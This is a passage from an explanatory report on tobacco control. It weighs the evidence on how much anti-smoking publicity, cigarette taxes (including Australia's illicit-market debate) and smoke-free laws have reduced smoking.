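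These later figures probably overstate the effect of publicity. Warner called the 79% a "pure" publicity effect, but his "campaign" covered nearly everything that had changed since 1964, including customs and the movement for non-smokers' rights. A second calculation, based on surveys of people born in different decades, put the number of smokers in 1985 at 56 million, compared with 91 million expected without the campaign. It required so many assumptions that *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* advises readers to conclude only that the campaign reduced the number of smokers, "apparently substantially".

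The figures for women, however, are fairly convincing evidence of some hidden response. The share of American women who smoked rose from about 25% in 1955 to 32% in 1964, following the path men had taken two or three decades earlier. It then stopped rising at about a third, whereas the share of men had reached more than half.

### Free airtime, 1967 to 1970

The free broadcasts began when John Banzhaf, a lawyer, complained to the television station WCBS-TV. According to the court opinion published by Justia, he argued that the rule on presenting both sides of a controversy applied to cigarette commercials because they showed smoking as manly, sociable and part of a full life. In June 1967 the Federal Communications Commission agreed that stations carrying such commercials must also give significant time to the health risks. In March 1969 it told television stations to show a significant number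 of the health messages in prime time. The Office on Smoking and Health valued the airtime at $75 million.

Consumption fell in all four years, which BMSG (2004), a group that studies media and public health, calls the first four-year decline since cigarettes appeared. Published estimates of how much the anti-smoking messages contributed range from no separate effect to 14% of consumption. One of the larger estimates is that cigarette commercials raised annual consumption by 95 cigarettes per adult, while the messages lowered it by 531. If those numbers are roughly right, the tobacco companies gained when Congress ended both in 1971.

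The rebound supports the view that the anti-smoking messages had reduced smoking. Consumption rose in 1971 and 1972 even though cigarettes were getting more expensive and their commercials had ended, and the loss of the messages is a plausible reason. But most of the rise came in 1973, when the real price had begun to fall, so cheaper cigarettes may explain that part.

Surveys suggest that many of the people who stopped smoking in these years did not start again. Smoking prevalence fell from 42.6% in 1966 to 37.4% in 1970, the fastest fall of the period, and was still 37.1% in 1974. In the spring of 1970, 4.2% of adults said they had given up within the past year, about twice the share in 1966 or 1975. Since consumption recovered after 1970 and prevalence did not, the remaining smokers must have been smoking more. Dividing consumption by prevalence gives about 29 cigarettes a day per smoker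 in 1970 and 31 in 1974. Some of that increase may have come from smokers switching to low-tar brands, which were becoming more popular, and smoking more to compensate.

Teenagers also responded to the messages. The one early study that looked at them separately found that the messages cut teenage smoking by 5.2% in the first year, but that the effect had weakened by the second year as the novelty wore off.

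### Who responded

National averages hide differences between groups. *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health* (Aizer and Stroud, 2010) used records of pregnant women who attended 12 American teaching hospitals between 1959 and 1966. Staff asked the women about smoking at the time, so the answers did not depend on memories from years later. Nearly half the women smoked.

Before the 1964 report, women who had not finished high school were about 5 percentage points more likely to smoke than those who had. By 1966 the difference was about 10 points. The better-educated women had cut down at once, while smoking among the less educated had risen enough to keep the average number of cigarettes unchanged. Anyone who looked only at total sales would have concluded that the report had no effect.

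Blood samples from some of the women showed that the change was real and that educated women had not simply become embarrassed to admit smoking. Aizer and Stroud found that the link between schooling and lower levels of cotinine, a by-product of nicotine, became 40% stronger after the report. Differences in income or intelligence test scores did not explain this. Women who smoked at least a pack a day hardly changed.

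When Aizer and Stroud followed the same women from one pregnancy to the next, they found a smaller difference between the education groups. The chance of smoking at all fell by a similar amount in both groups, although high school graduates cut their daily cigarettes by twice as much. So the less educated women did not simply ignore the report, and part of the widening gap probably came from disadvantaged women who took up smoking during those years.

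The result also may not apply to everyone, because these women were poorer than average and pregnancy gave them a special reason to pay attention. *Education, Information and Smoking Decisions* (de Walque, 2010) reconstructed the smoking histories of American adults and found that smoking fell earliest and furthest among college graduates after 1950. An earlier version of that work found no sudden change in 1964. People interviewed decades later may not remember exactly when they stopped, which would blur a sudden change, but educated smokers had probably also been reacting to the news since the 1950s.

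Friends and neighbours seem to have strengthened the response. In cities where people with more and less schooling lived apart, four extra years of schooling was associated with a further drop of nearly 4 percentage points in the likelihood of smoking after the report. In more mixed cities the further drop was less than 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. An educated woman with educated neighbours was more likely to hear about the risk from them and had fewer smokers around her to make stopping harder.

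Prevalence fell at every level of schooling over the next six decades, but at very different speeds:

| Schooling | 1966 | 1991 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 41.7% | 31.4% | 15.5% |
| High school diploma | 44.7% | 30.6% | 13.8% |
| Some college | 44.8% | 25.5% | 9.9% |
| College degree | 35.3% | 13.9% | 4.2% |

People who had not finished high school were about 1.2 times as likely to smoke as college graduates in 1966 and nearly four times as likely in 2024. The categories changed slightly between surveys. The 2024 column, from *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults*, leaves out people with two-year degrees (10.9%) and people with a GED certificate, who smoke more than any other educational group. Its last row includes only people whose highest degree is a bachelor's, and those who went on to graduate school smoke even less.

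In 2024, people on low incomes were nearly three times as likely to smoke as those on high incomes. In Aizer and Stroud's sample from the early 1960s, by contrast, women with more money were more likely to smoke.

Public health experts sometimes overstate this gap. In Harvard Chan School's *U.S. smoking rate hits an all-time low*, the tobacco researcher Vaughan Rees said that the poorest and least educated Americans smoke at three or more times the general rate, and that their rates have barely changed in several decades. In the survey, only GED holders come close to three times the general rate, and people on low incomes smoke at 1.6 times that rate. The table also shows that prevalence among people who had not finished high school halved between 1991 and 2024.

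Among white Americans, however, the gap is wider than in these national figures. Tang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA*, compared people with at most 11 years of schooling with those who had at least 13. Between 1990 and 2024 the difference in smoking prevalence grew from 27 to 30 percentage points among white men, and from 21 to 37 among white women. Some of this increase reflects a change in the less educated group, which has shrunk by about 70% since 1992 and whose remaining members are probably more disadvantaged than their predecessors.

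Tang and colleagues also estimated that 3.2 million fewer white Americans aged 30 to 79 would have died between 1992 and 2019 if death rates in the less educated groups had improved as fast as in the most educated group. They attributed 63% of those extra deaths to smoking and 3% to opioids. They estimated the smoking share indirectly, using lung cancer deaths to infer how much each group had smoked.

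Such a gap need not be permanent. Among pregnant women, each extra year of schooling was associated with 0.21 fewer cigarettes a day in 1969, 0.48 fewer in 1980 and 0.14 fewer in 2006. Aizer and Stroud attribute the later narrowing to knowledge gradually reaching everyone, though the difference also had to shrink as fewer pregnant women smoked.

### Warnings on packs and paid campaigns

A pack-a-day smoker may see the warning label 20 times a day, at no cost to the government. The first American label, in 1966, was a short line of text. Many countries have since adopted large warnings with photographs of diseased lungs or mouths. Pictures are harder to overlook, and people who read poorly can understand them.

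There is little direct evidence that text or picture warnings make people stop smoking. Wilson, Avila Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, found only four usable studies. One examined Australia's introduction of six rotating text warnings, and another examined Canada's introduction of pictures covering half the pack. Neither detected a significant fall in smoking prevalence. When Australia enlarged its text warnings from 15% to 25% of the pack, 11% of smokers quit, but nobody knows how many would have quit anyway.

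That last problem affects most research on warnings. A country usually changes every pack at about the same time, so no group of smokers keeps the old ones for comparison. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* (Hoffman and Tan, 2015) was somewhat more positive. Two of the three reviews it examined found that pack warnings reduced smoking or helped people quit, and the third found no effect. Large pictures probably work better than small text, but these studies don't establish by how much. Comparisons across many countries provide a separate estimate.

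Researchers can test paid media campaigns more easily because the amount of advertising varies from month to month. One Australian study that Wilson and colleagues describe tracked monthly adult smoking prevalence alongside the amount of graphic anti-smoking advertising on television. An extra 1,000 gross rating points, which gave the average person about ten chances to see an advertisement, lowered prevalence by 0.8% within two months, after allowing for the price of cigarettes. The effect then faded quickly, much as it had after the American broadcasts ended.

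Campaigns aimed at young people have better results, perhaps because it is easier to put someone off starting than to end an addiction. Most of the studies in the same review found that these campaigns cut the odds of starting to smoke by 20 to 40%. The successful ones included large American campaigns about how tobacco companies deceived the public. However, Hoffman and Tan report one review that found inconsistent effects on young people, and another that found too little evidence to say whether campaigns work for poorer smokers. The lack of evidence on poorer smokers matters because poorer people now smoke the most.

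### Was information enough?

Information was not enough to make most smokers stop soon after 1964. Of American adults who had ever smoked, 24% had stopped by 1965 and 48% by 1991, when a quarter of all adults still smoked.

Some smokers did not yet know the risks. Most smokers in 1966 thought the link with cancer was unproven, and surveys in the 1970s found that many believed some cigarettes carried little or no risk. But a large share evidently knew enough to worry and kept smoking. Low-tar cigarettes grew from 2 or 3% of the market in the late 1960s to 56% in 1981, and smokers who saw no danger would have had little reason to switch.

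Addiction is the most likely reason. A smoker who accepts the evidence and tries to stop still has to get through craving and anxiety, which may be why the pack-a-day women in Aizer and Stroud's study barely changed. Differences in knowledge also don't explain much of the gap in smoking between people with more and less schooling. Two studies that Aizer and Stroud cite found that among people who knew equally well what smoking does, the better educated were still less likely to smoke. In 2024 figures from the American Cancer Society's *Recent successful cessation among US adults 18 years and older by education*, people with more schooling and income were still more likely to succeed when they tried to quit.

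The best argument for publicity is that it made later laws possible. States raised cigarette taxes steadily in the eight years after the 1964 report, and Warner treated those increases as partly a response to it. He also found that consumption fell as states restricted smoking in public places after 1973, but he doubted that the laws caused the fall. He thought both happened because the public had learned about the risks and turned against smoking. Another early study concluded that places where people already smoked less were more likely to pass such laws.

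This evidence is only suggestive, because knowledge, customs and laws were all changing together. The early state bans on cigarettes make it more persuasive, because they had no medical consensus behind them and were all gone by the end of 1927. Legislators who acted after 1964 had the medical evidence, and as more people quit, they had fewer smokers to offend.

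## How much do higher taxes reduce smoking?

Smokers pay a cigarette tax whether or not they believe the health warnings, so it can influence people whom publicity does not. In most studies, a 10% rise in price lowers the number of adult smokers by about 1 to 3%. Teenagers have usually responded more strongly, though their response in the United States seems to have weakened since about 2005. The sharpest current dispute is over Australia, where legal cigarettes cost so much that illegal sellers have taken a large share of the market.

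### How a tax acts on smokers

Economists describe the response to price with the price elasticity, the percentage change in smoking for each 1% change in price:

price elasticity = percentage change in smoking ÷ percentage change in price

At an elasticity of −0.4, a 10% price rise cuts smoking by about 4%, but "smoking" can mean the number of smokers or the number of cigarettes. Total consumption is the number of smokers multiplied by the average number of cigarettes each one smokes, so its elasticity is roughly the sum of the elasticities of the two. If consumption has an elasticity of −0.4 and prevalence one of −0.2, a 10% price rise leaves about 2% fewer smokers, and those who remain smoke about 2% less. Having fewer smokers matters more for health, because people who only cut down can compensate by inhaling more smoke from each cigarette, as smokers of low-tar brands did.

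Consumption and prevalence can respond by very different amounts. Wilson and colleagues describe a Mexican study that estimated an elasticity of −0.52 for consumption but only −0.06 for prevalence. However, the data covered whole households, so they missed anyone who quit while someone else at home still smoked.

Tax is also only part of the price of cigarettes, so the price rises by a smaller percentage than the tax. Suppose a pack costs $8, of which $3 is tax, and the government adds another $1 that sellers pass on in full. The tax rises by 33%, but the price rises by only 12.5%. With the elasticities above, the number of smokers falls by a little over 2%, consumption falls by almost 5%, and tax revenue rises by about 27%. A tax rise can therefore meet a finance ministry's revenue goals while doing little to reduce smoking.

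Inflation reduces the real value of any tax set as a fixed sum per pack. If prices rise by 3% a year, a $1 tax loses half its value in about 24 years. And if wages grow 1% a year faster than prices, even a tax that keeps up with inflation shrinks by a fifth relative to wages over those 24 years. Governments therefore have to raise the tax repeatedly just to keep cigarettes equally hard to afford.

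According to Wilson and colleagues, teenagers respond more strongly than adults to higher prices because they have less money to spend. Many teenagers are also not yet dependent on nicotine, and those who stop buying cigarettes have none to share with friends. Preventing a teenager from starting has benefits that last for decades, so a tax rise can keep lowering adult smoking rates long after the price stops rising.

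### A worked example

Levy, Sánchez-Romero and colleagues (2021), in *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, give the inflation-adjusted price of an American pack as $1.75 in 1993 and $6.60 in 2019. Their model also assumes an elasticity of prevalence for each age group, based on earlier research. If the elasticity stays constant as the price rises, then:

new prevalence = old prevalence × (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

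The price rose to 3.77 times its earlier level. For people aged 35 to 64, whose elasticity is −0.1, prevalence falls to 3.77^−0.1 = 0.88 times what it would have been, or about 12% fewer smokers. Multiplying the 277% price rise by 0.1 would give 28%, which overstates the fall because each further rise affects only the remaining smokers. For the youngest group, the same method would give an impossible fall of 166%.

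The real price probably rose less than this. Levy and colleagues describe the figures as adjusted for inflation, but $1.75 is close to what a pack cost in American shops in 1993. If these are shop prices, general inflation of about 77% accounts for part of the increase, and the real price only slightly more than doubled. The last column of the table allows for that.

| Age | Elasticity of prevalence | Fewer smokers if the real price rose 277% | Fewer smokers if it rose 113% |
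|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | −0.6 | 55% | 36% |
| 18–24 | −0.4 | 41% | 26% |
| 25–34 | −0.2 | 23% | 14% |
| 35–64 | −0.1 | 12% | 7% |

In the National Health Interview Survey, smoking among people aged 45 to 64 fell by nearly 40% between 1993 and 2018. On these assumptions, higher prices account for between a fifth and a third of that decline. The true share may be larger, because people aged 45 to 64 in 2018 were 20 to 39 in 1993, and some of them faced the higher prices at an age when they were more responsive to price.

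### Where the estimates come from

Most American estimates rely on state taxes. States raise them at different times and by different amounts, so researchers can compare the change in smoking in a state that raised its tax with the change in states that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between states that could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the tax. Tobacco-growing states, for example, tend to have low taxes and many smokers, but the low taxes are only one reason for the smoking.

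The design can't control for a change in attitudes that leads a state's residents to smoke less and its legislators to raise the tax at about the same time. This is a real concern because Warner believed that publicity prompted many of the tax rises after 1964. The design also can't use price rises that reached the whole country at once, such as the one that followed the 1998 settlement.

National tax rises, like new pack warnings, are even harder to study because there is no comparison group. Researchers have to compare smoking before and after the change, or follow prices and smoking over many years. Governments also often introduce other measures at the same time, as some did when they joined the WHO's tobacco treaty.

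Despite these problems, Wilson and colleagues rated the evidence as high in strength only for price. They found 35 studies of tobacco taxes and prices. All nine studies of smoking prevalence among young people found that higher prices reduced it, at least in some groups, and so did 12 of the 16 on adults. The evidence on adult quitting was weaker. Three of six studies found a clear effect, and another found one that lasted only four months.

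The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Elasticities of prevalence ranged from −1.41 to −0.10 among young people and from −0.45 to 0.10 among adults, where the 0.10 would mean that higher prices went with slightly more smoking. Estimates for all ages were −0.30 in South Africa and −0.10 in Russia, and a study of the European Union found no link between how affordable cigarettes were and how many people smoked. Most of the newer estimates for adults, including those reviewed in *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim, 2022), lie between −0.1 and −0.3.

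The same price rise may reduce smoking more in poorer countries. Wilson and colleagues cite a review that put the price elasticity of consumption at −0.8 in low- and middle-income countries and −0.4 in rich ones. But their own search found only eight studies from poorer countries on any tobacco measure. In China, smoking prevalence responded little to price, perhaps because smokers had many cheaper brands to switch to.

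### Do taxes still deter American teenagers?

Early studies of teenagers compared places with high and low taxes and found large effects. The estimated effects shrank when economists accounted for lasting differences between states. *Can Cigarette Taxes Still Reduce Teen Smoking* reports that a 2002 study that accounted for these differences found little or no effect on whether teenagers started smoking. Carpenter and Cook then used a much larger school survey covering 1991 to 2005. They found that higher taxes did reduce teenage smoking, but by less than the early studies had suggested.

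Hansen, Sabia and Rees (2015), in *Have Cigarette Taxes Lost their Bite?*, repeated that analysis with four more rounds of the survey, from 2007 to 2013. Teenagers had become much less responsive to taxes after 2005, and the four new rounds alone showed little sign that taxes reduced their smoking at all.

Nationally, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to 11% in 2015, while taxes were rising, as Hansen and colleagues point out. But those two trends alone don't show that the taxes caused the fall. If taxes had driven the later part of it, teenage smoking should have dropped more in the states that raised them most, and there is little evidence that it did after 2007.

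This result weakens the usual argument that taxes work mainly by stopping young people from starting, at least in the United States today. There may still be a modest effect that four rounds of a survey can miss, especially once few teenagers smoke. Earlier tax rises may also have already deterred the teenagers who cared most about price. A tax rise could still reduce teenage smoking by a large amount in a country where many teenagers smoke and cigarettes are cheap.

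### Poor smokers and state borders

A tax per pack takes a larger share of a poor smoker's income than a rich smoker's, and poor people are more likely to smoke. With the example's $1 rise, someone who smokes a pack a day pays an extra $365 a year, which is 1.8% of a $20,000 income and 0.4% of a $100,000 income. *A levy on the poor* (Martin and Jegasothy, 2026) makes this argument against Australia's tobacco tax.

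Supporters of the tax usually reply that poorer smokers are more sensitive to price, so more of them quit and they gain the most in health and money. A pack-a-day smoker who quits when the price reaches $9 saves nearly $3,300 a year. But with an elasticity of −0.2, about 98 of every 100 smokers keep smoking after the $1 rise and pay the higher price. Even if poorer smokers were twice as responsive, about 95 would. The objection seems strong for adults already addicted and much weaker for young people who have not started. Spending the revenue on helping smokers quit would partly answer it, though American states spent most of their settlement money on other things.

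Smokers can also avoid a tax by buying cigarettes across a border. When residents of a high-tax state do this, sales in their state fall by more than smoking does, so studies based on sales overstate how much the tax reduces smoking. Surveys of smokers avoid that error. Their results also reflect the tax's weaker effect near a border, where smokers who can buy cheaper cigarettes nearby have less reason to quit. People who live far from a border can avoid the tax by buying cigarettes on the black market.

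### Australia's two sets of figures

Australia's tobacco excise, its tax on tobacco, rose by 112% between 2017 and 2025, according to the Shepparton News. The price of legal tobacco has almost tripled since December 2016, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics attributes to the excise in a statement quoted in the Bunbury Herald's *Australia nicotine consumption skyrockets 40 per cent since 2017*. But a tax that little more than doubles cannot triple a price by itself, so tobacco companies and shops probably raised their part of the price too. The price of illegal tobacco stayed roughly constant. Chapman (2026), in *Australian smoking and vaping rates fall yet again*, puts a legal pack at about 50 Australian dollars and an illegal one at 10 to 15.

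Two sets of official figures show what happened next. In July 2026 the AIHW, the government's health statistics agency, published the results of a national household survey of more than 17,500 people aged 14 and over in *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years*. A month earlier, the Bureau of Statistics had published an estimate of nicotine consumption based on sewage. People who use nicotine excrete cotinine and other by-products in their urine, so the concentration of these by-products in wastewater shows roughly how much nicotine a population has used. The Bureau compared this total with legal sales to estimate how much came from illegal products. Macquarie University's *Four out of five cigarettes smoked in Australia are illegal* gives the resulting shares.

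| Measure | Earlier | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 14 and over who smoke daily | 8.3% (2022–23) | 5.6% | AIHW |
| Smokers who recently used illegal tobacco | 16.7% (2022–23) | 34% | AIHW |
| Total nicotine consumed | 100 (2017) | about 140 | Shepparton News |
| Legal tobacco consumed | 100 (2017) | less than a third of that | Shepparton News |
| Illegal share of all nicotine products | 12% (2017) | 80% | Macquarie University |

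Supporters of the tax cite the survey, while critics cite the sewage data. Jacinta Reddan, who heads Cancer Council Australia, said the survey should end suggestions that the country needs to weaken its tobacco controls because of illegal tobacco. Mary Aldred, an opposition member of parliament, argues in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Aldred blasts tobacco policy as nicotine consumption surges* that high taxes have driven people to the black market instead of reducing smoking.

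The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, since the survey counts people and the sewage tests measure nicotine. The population grew by 14%, which reduces the 40% rise in nicotine to about 23% per person. Vapes account for much of the rest. The University of Queensland's *Wastewater samples reveal soaring illicit tobacco trends* (2026) reports that the share of nicotine from vaping and other non-tobacco products rose from 5.4% to 26.3% over seven years. If those shares applied to the Bureau's total, tobacco nicotine per person would be about 4% lower in 2025 than in 2017. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies, and the vaping share may have changed since 2023.

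Even so, a 4% fall is hard to reconcile with a survey in which daily smoking fell by a third in less than three years. Chapman, a public health researcher who supports the tax, thinks it "highly plausible" that existing smokers are taking in more nicotine. The Bureau says it can't tell from its method whether more people are using tobacco or the same people are using more.

The national survey may overstate how fast smoking has fallen recently. Daily smoking fell by about 4% a year between 2001 and 2022–23, and then apparently by about 13% a year, just as cheap illegal cigarettes were spreading. A new company took over the survey in 2025, and the AIHW had not released the response rate when the results came out, according to the University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026). Several state surveys also show a decline, so smoking probably did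 fall.

The sewage estimates are uncertain too. The Bureau calls its estimates experimental, and they also capture nicotine from patches and gum. The University of Queensland's *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* found that total nicotine use was stable in major cities and fell elsewhere from 2017 to 2023, while the Bureau found an overall rise, mostly after 2021. Both found that illegal tobacco use grew, and the Queensland study estimated an increase from 1,350 tonnes in 2017 to 3,400 in 2023.

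### How large is the black market, and would a tax cut shrink it?

Estimates of the illegal share depend heavily on what they cover. The 80% includes vapes, most of which are illegal in Australia, so it does not mean that four out of five cigarettes are illegal. For tobacco, *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, by the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, collects three official figures. The tax office estimated 25% for 2023–24 and warned that this might be too low. The commissioner responsible for illegal tobacco estimated 50 to 60% for 2024–25, and the Bureau's data give 69% on a comparable basis.

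Only 34% of smokers surveyed said they had recently used illegal tobacco. The University of Sydney suggests that these people may smoke more per day than others, but that alone can hardly explain the difference. To consume 69% of the tobacco, they would each have to smoke more than four times as much as the average smoker who buys legally. To consume even 50%, they would have to smoke almost twice as much. Some smokers probably don't admit to buying illegal tobacco or don't realise that they have, or else the Bureau's estimate is too high.

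These numbers weaken both sides' arguments. If most tobacco escapes the tax, the tax can hardly have directly caused much of the latest fall in smoking, although it may still deter people who don't know where to buy illegally or don't want to. And if smoking fell while cheap cigarettes were easy to find, price may matter less than either side assumes. Deaths among older smokers, changing customs and a switch to vaping could all have outweighed the effect of price.

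In August 2026 two parties proposed large tax cuts to make legal cigarettes competitive with illegal ones again. According to *Lowering tobacco tax for dummies* (Chapman, 2026), the right-wing party One Nation proposed a cut of 75%, and the Liberals, the larger partner in the opposition Coalition, proposed 80%. If excise makes up 30 dollars of a 50-dollar pack, an 80% cut would lower the price to 26 dollars. That is still about twice the illegal price, and illegal sellers could lower theirs too.

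Some smokers would pay the difference for a familiar brand or to stay within the law. The tax cut would do little harm to those who already smoke illegal cigarettes, because they don't pay the tax now. The risk is to people who have no illegal supplier and would see the price of cigarettes suddenly halve. The Public Health Association of Australia similarly warns in The AIMN's *Coalition walks away after decades of bipartisanship in tobacco control policy* (2026) that more children could become addicted and fewer smokers could quit. Cancer Council Australia adds that tobacco companies would profit while the illegal market continued.

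The alternative is enforcement, which has a poor record. Border officials seized 2.53 billion cigarettes in 2024–25 and said they could not solve the problem by seizures. Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won’t Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) points to countries that brought illegal trade under control by other means. Tobacconists are an obvious place for Australia to begin, since 57% of the people who bought illegal branded cigarettes said they got them there, and inspectors can find a shop much more easily than a smuggler. But as long as a legal pack costs three to five times as much as an illegal one, new sellers will have a strong reason to replace those who are caught.

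## Do smoke-free laws make people smoke less?

Smoke-free laws make smoking less convenient by forbidding it in workplaces, restaurants, bars or other shared places. They clearly reduce the amount of smoke that other people breathe. They probably reduce smoking a little too, mainly among people whose employers still allowed smoking at work before the law. But in most places researchers have studied, the number of smokers fell no faster after the law than before.

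### Two aims

Most smoke-free laws are meant mainly to protect non-smokers, and secondarily to help smokers stop. If every smoker steps outside and smokes as much as before, the people indoors still breathe cleaner air. Evidence about non-smokers' smoke exposure and illness therefore helps show whether a law protects them, but finding out whether it reduces smoking requires counts of smokers and cigarettes.

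There is strong evidence that smoke-free laws reduce exposure to secondhand smoke. *Impact of the "Tobacco control law" on exposure to environmental tobacco smoke* found that the share of indoor workers in Spain who reported breathing smoke at work fell from 40.5% to 9.0% after a new law. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France’s Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that 47.8% of smokers had noticed people smoking at their workplace before the law, compared with 14.5% five years after it. The most thorough review is *Legislative smoking bans for reducing harms from secondhand smoke exposure, smoking prevalence* (Frazer, Callinan and colleagues, 2016), written for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It excluded studies that measured only exposure because an earlier version had already settled that question.

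### How a law might help smokers stop

A worker who can't smoke at a desk has to wait for a break and go outside, so some cigarettes are no longer worth the effort. Smoke-free laws also remove cues to smoke. In a smoke-free café, smokers drink their coffee without a cigarette and don't see or smell other people smoking. Hopkins, Razi and colleagues (2010), in *Smokefree Policies to Reduce Tobacco Use*, add that a law may prompt smokers to try to quit, and that those who try have fewer opportunities to relapse.

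Some smokers respond to a smoke-free law by trying to quit. *A new national smokefree law increased calls to a national quitline* reports that more people in New Zealand registered with the quitline when the law began, even after researchers allowed for television advertising. *Impact of Scottish Smoke-Free Legislation on Smoking Quit Attempts and Prevalence* reports that shops in Scotland sold more nicotine patches and gum, but only for a short time. It also notes that only 2 to 3% of attempts to quit succeed. At that rate, if a law persuaded an extra 10% of all smokers to try once, only about 1 smoker in 400 would quit as a result.

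### Workplaces with and without bans

Many American employers banned smoking before any law required it, so researchers could compare workers with and without bans. Evans, Farrelly and Montgomery (1999) did this in *Do Workplace Smoking Bans Reduce Smoking?*, using National Health Interview Survey data on 18,090 indoor workers from 1991 and 1993. Where employers banned smoking in work areas, 21.5% of workers smoked, compared with 29.7% elsewhere. After adjusting for age, schooling, income, occupation and other differences, they estimated that a ban reduced the share of workers who smoked by 5.7 percentage points. Those who still smoked had about 2.5 fewer cigarettes a day. In a second, larger survey, the estimated fall in the share who smoked was 4.8 points.

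However, smokers may avoid jobs where they can't smoke. Evans and colleagues give the example of a firm where 25% of workers smoke and a quarter of the staff leave each year. If only 15% of the replacements smoke, the firm's smoking rate falls to 22.5% in a year, even if nobody quits smoking.

Their own data contained signs of such sorting. Workers under a ban were more likely to wear seat belts and less likely to salt their food, and no smoking rule could cause either. They were also 4.9 percentage points more likely never to have smoked, which a ban at work can hardly explain because most smokers start young. If people who never smoked account for 4.9 of the 5.7 points, less than one point can come from smokers who quit.

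Evans and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that smokers were simply avoiding or leaving firms with bans. If bans reduce smoking, they should have the largest effect on people who spend the most time at work, and the estimated effect rose from 2.9 points for people working under 20 hours a week to 6.7 points for those working 50 or more. If smokers were avoiding or leaving these firms, the gap in smoking between workplaces with and without bans should be widest among recent recruits. It was narrowest among them, at 3.1 points, though chance could explain the differences between newer and longer-serving staff.

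The third test used the size of the workplace. Sites with at least 50 employees were 21.5 points more likely to ban smoking, but their workers did not have noticeably healthier habits in other respects. Any difference in smoking between large and small sites should therefore come from the bans:

effect of a ban = difference in smoking between large and small sites ÷ difference in the share with a ban

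This gave a fall of 6.3 points, close to the original estimate, but it is based on a difference in smoking of only about 1.35 points between large and small sites. The margin of error for the 6.3-point estimate runs from slightly below zero to about 13 points. The result is consistent with a real effect of 5 or 6 points, but also with a much smaller one.

*Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) combined 26 studies from the United States, Australia, Canada and Germany. In totally smoke-free workplaces, the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and those who kept smoking had 3.1 fewer cigarettes a day. Policies that still allowed smoking in some areas had about half the effect. Philip Morris had reached a similar conclusion in 1992. Its private estimate, which it had no obvious reason to exaggerate, was that making every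 workplace smoke-free would cut total cigarette consumption by about 10%.

However, studies with stronger designs found smaller effects. Across 21 studies that Hopkins and colleagues reviewed, smoking prevalence fell by a median of 3.4 percentage points. The median fall was 1.4 points in the six studies with stronger designs and 5.5 points in those with the weakest designs, which compared workers at a single time or tracked one group without a comparison group. Evans and colleagues' study belongs with the weaker ones because it compared workers at a single time, although it tested for sorting more carefully than most.

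A law also has less effect on workers whose employers already ban smoking. *How Do Workplace Smoking Laws Work?* studied local laws in Ontario, Canada, and found that they made workplace bans more common only among blue-collar workers. These workers' exposure to smoke fell by 25 to 30%, and they smoked less. Little changed for office workers, since most of their employers had banned smoking years earlier. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues describe American research in which bans in bars reduced smoking among bartenders but not among other workers.

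### National laws since Ireland's

In 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor public places, including pubs. Researchers often study such laws with an interrupted time series, which tests whether the level or slope of a trend changed when a measure began. One study in the Cochrane review used this method for Ireland and 20 other places, most of them American states and Canadian provinces. Smoking dropped immediately in Ireland and Washington State, and began to fall faster in six other American states. The trend did not change in the other 13 places. Smoking was already falling before the law in 18 of the 21.

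The Irish result is itself uncertain. Two smaller studies found slightly fewer smokers a year after the law, one among bar staff and one among the general public, but neither could rule out chance. Elsewhere in Europe, early falls tended to disappear when researchers followed them for longer:

| Country | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Some evidence of a short-term fall | No change in the earlier trend over eight years |
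| Scotland | A fall in the months before the law began | Back to the earlier trend within nine months |
| Spain (partial ban) | Fewer smokers than expected after one year | Back to the expected level after three years |

The largest reported falls in smoking come from studies of single cities. In Saskatoon, Canada, prevalence dropped from 24.1% to 18.2% in the year after a ban. In Lexington, Kentucky, and the county around it, prevalence dropped from 25.7% to 17.5% in 20 months. Both figures probably overstate the effect of the bans. They exceed the 5.7-point fall that Evans and colleagues reported only for people who worked under a ban, and the effect across a whole city should be smaller because many adults have no job or already work in a smoke-free building. The Saskatoon study also had no comparison area, though the Kentucky study did.

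The workplace studies imply only a small national effect. In the United States around 2000, about half of adults worked indoors outside the home, and 31% of them had workplaces that were not yet smoke-free. If Fichtenberg and Glantz's 3.8-point reduction applied to all of these remaining workers, making every workplace smoke-free would lower national prevalence by 3.8 × 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.6 points. Employers' own bans had already had much of their effect. They covered about a quarter of American workers in 1985 and 70% of indoor workers in 1993, and Evans and colleagues calculated that this expansion lowered smoking among workers by 1.7 points.

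Surveys can easily miss a change of 0.6 percentage points. In *Effect of Smoke-Free Legislation on Adult Smoking Behaviour in England* (2011), Lee, Glantz and Millett examined 54,333 people surveyed between 2003 and 2008 and found no significant change in the smoking trend after England's 2007 law. With about 9,000 people surveyed a year, each year's figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points either way. The study could therefore have missed a small effect, though it is evidence against a large one.

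Smoke-free laws also differ from one another. Usidame Peters, McArthur and Titus (2024), in *Strengthening tobacco control research*, point out that some American states exempt certain places, and that others pass tax rises or other measures at about the same time. Ohio began enforcing its law only four months after it took effect. A law might also reduce smoking gradually by changing what people think of smoking, and a search for a sudden break in the trend would miss that effect.

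### Do smokers smoke at home instead?

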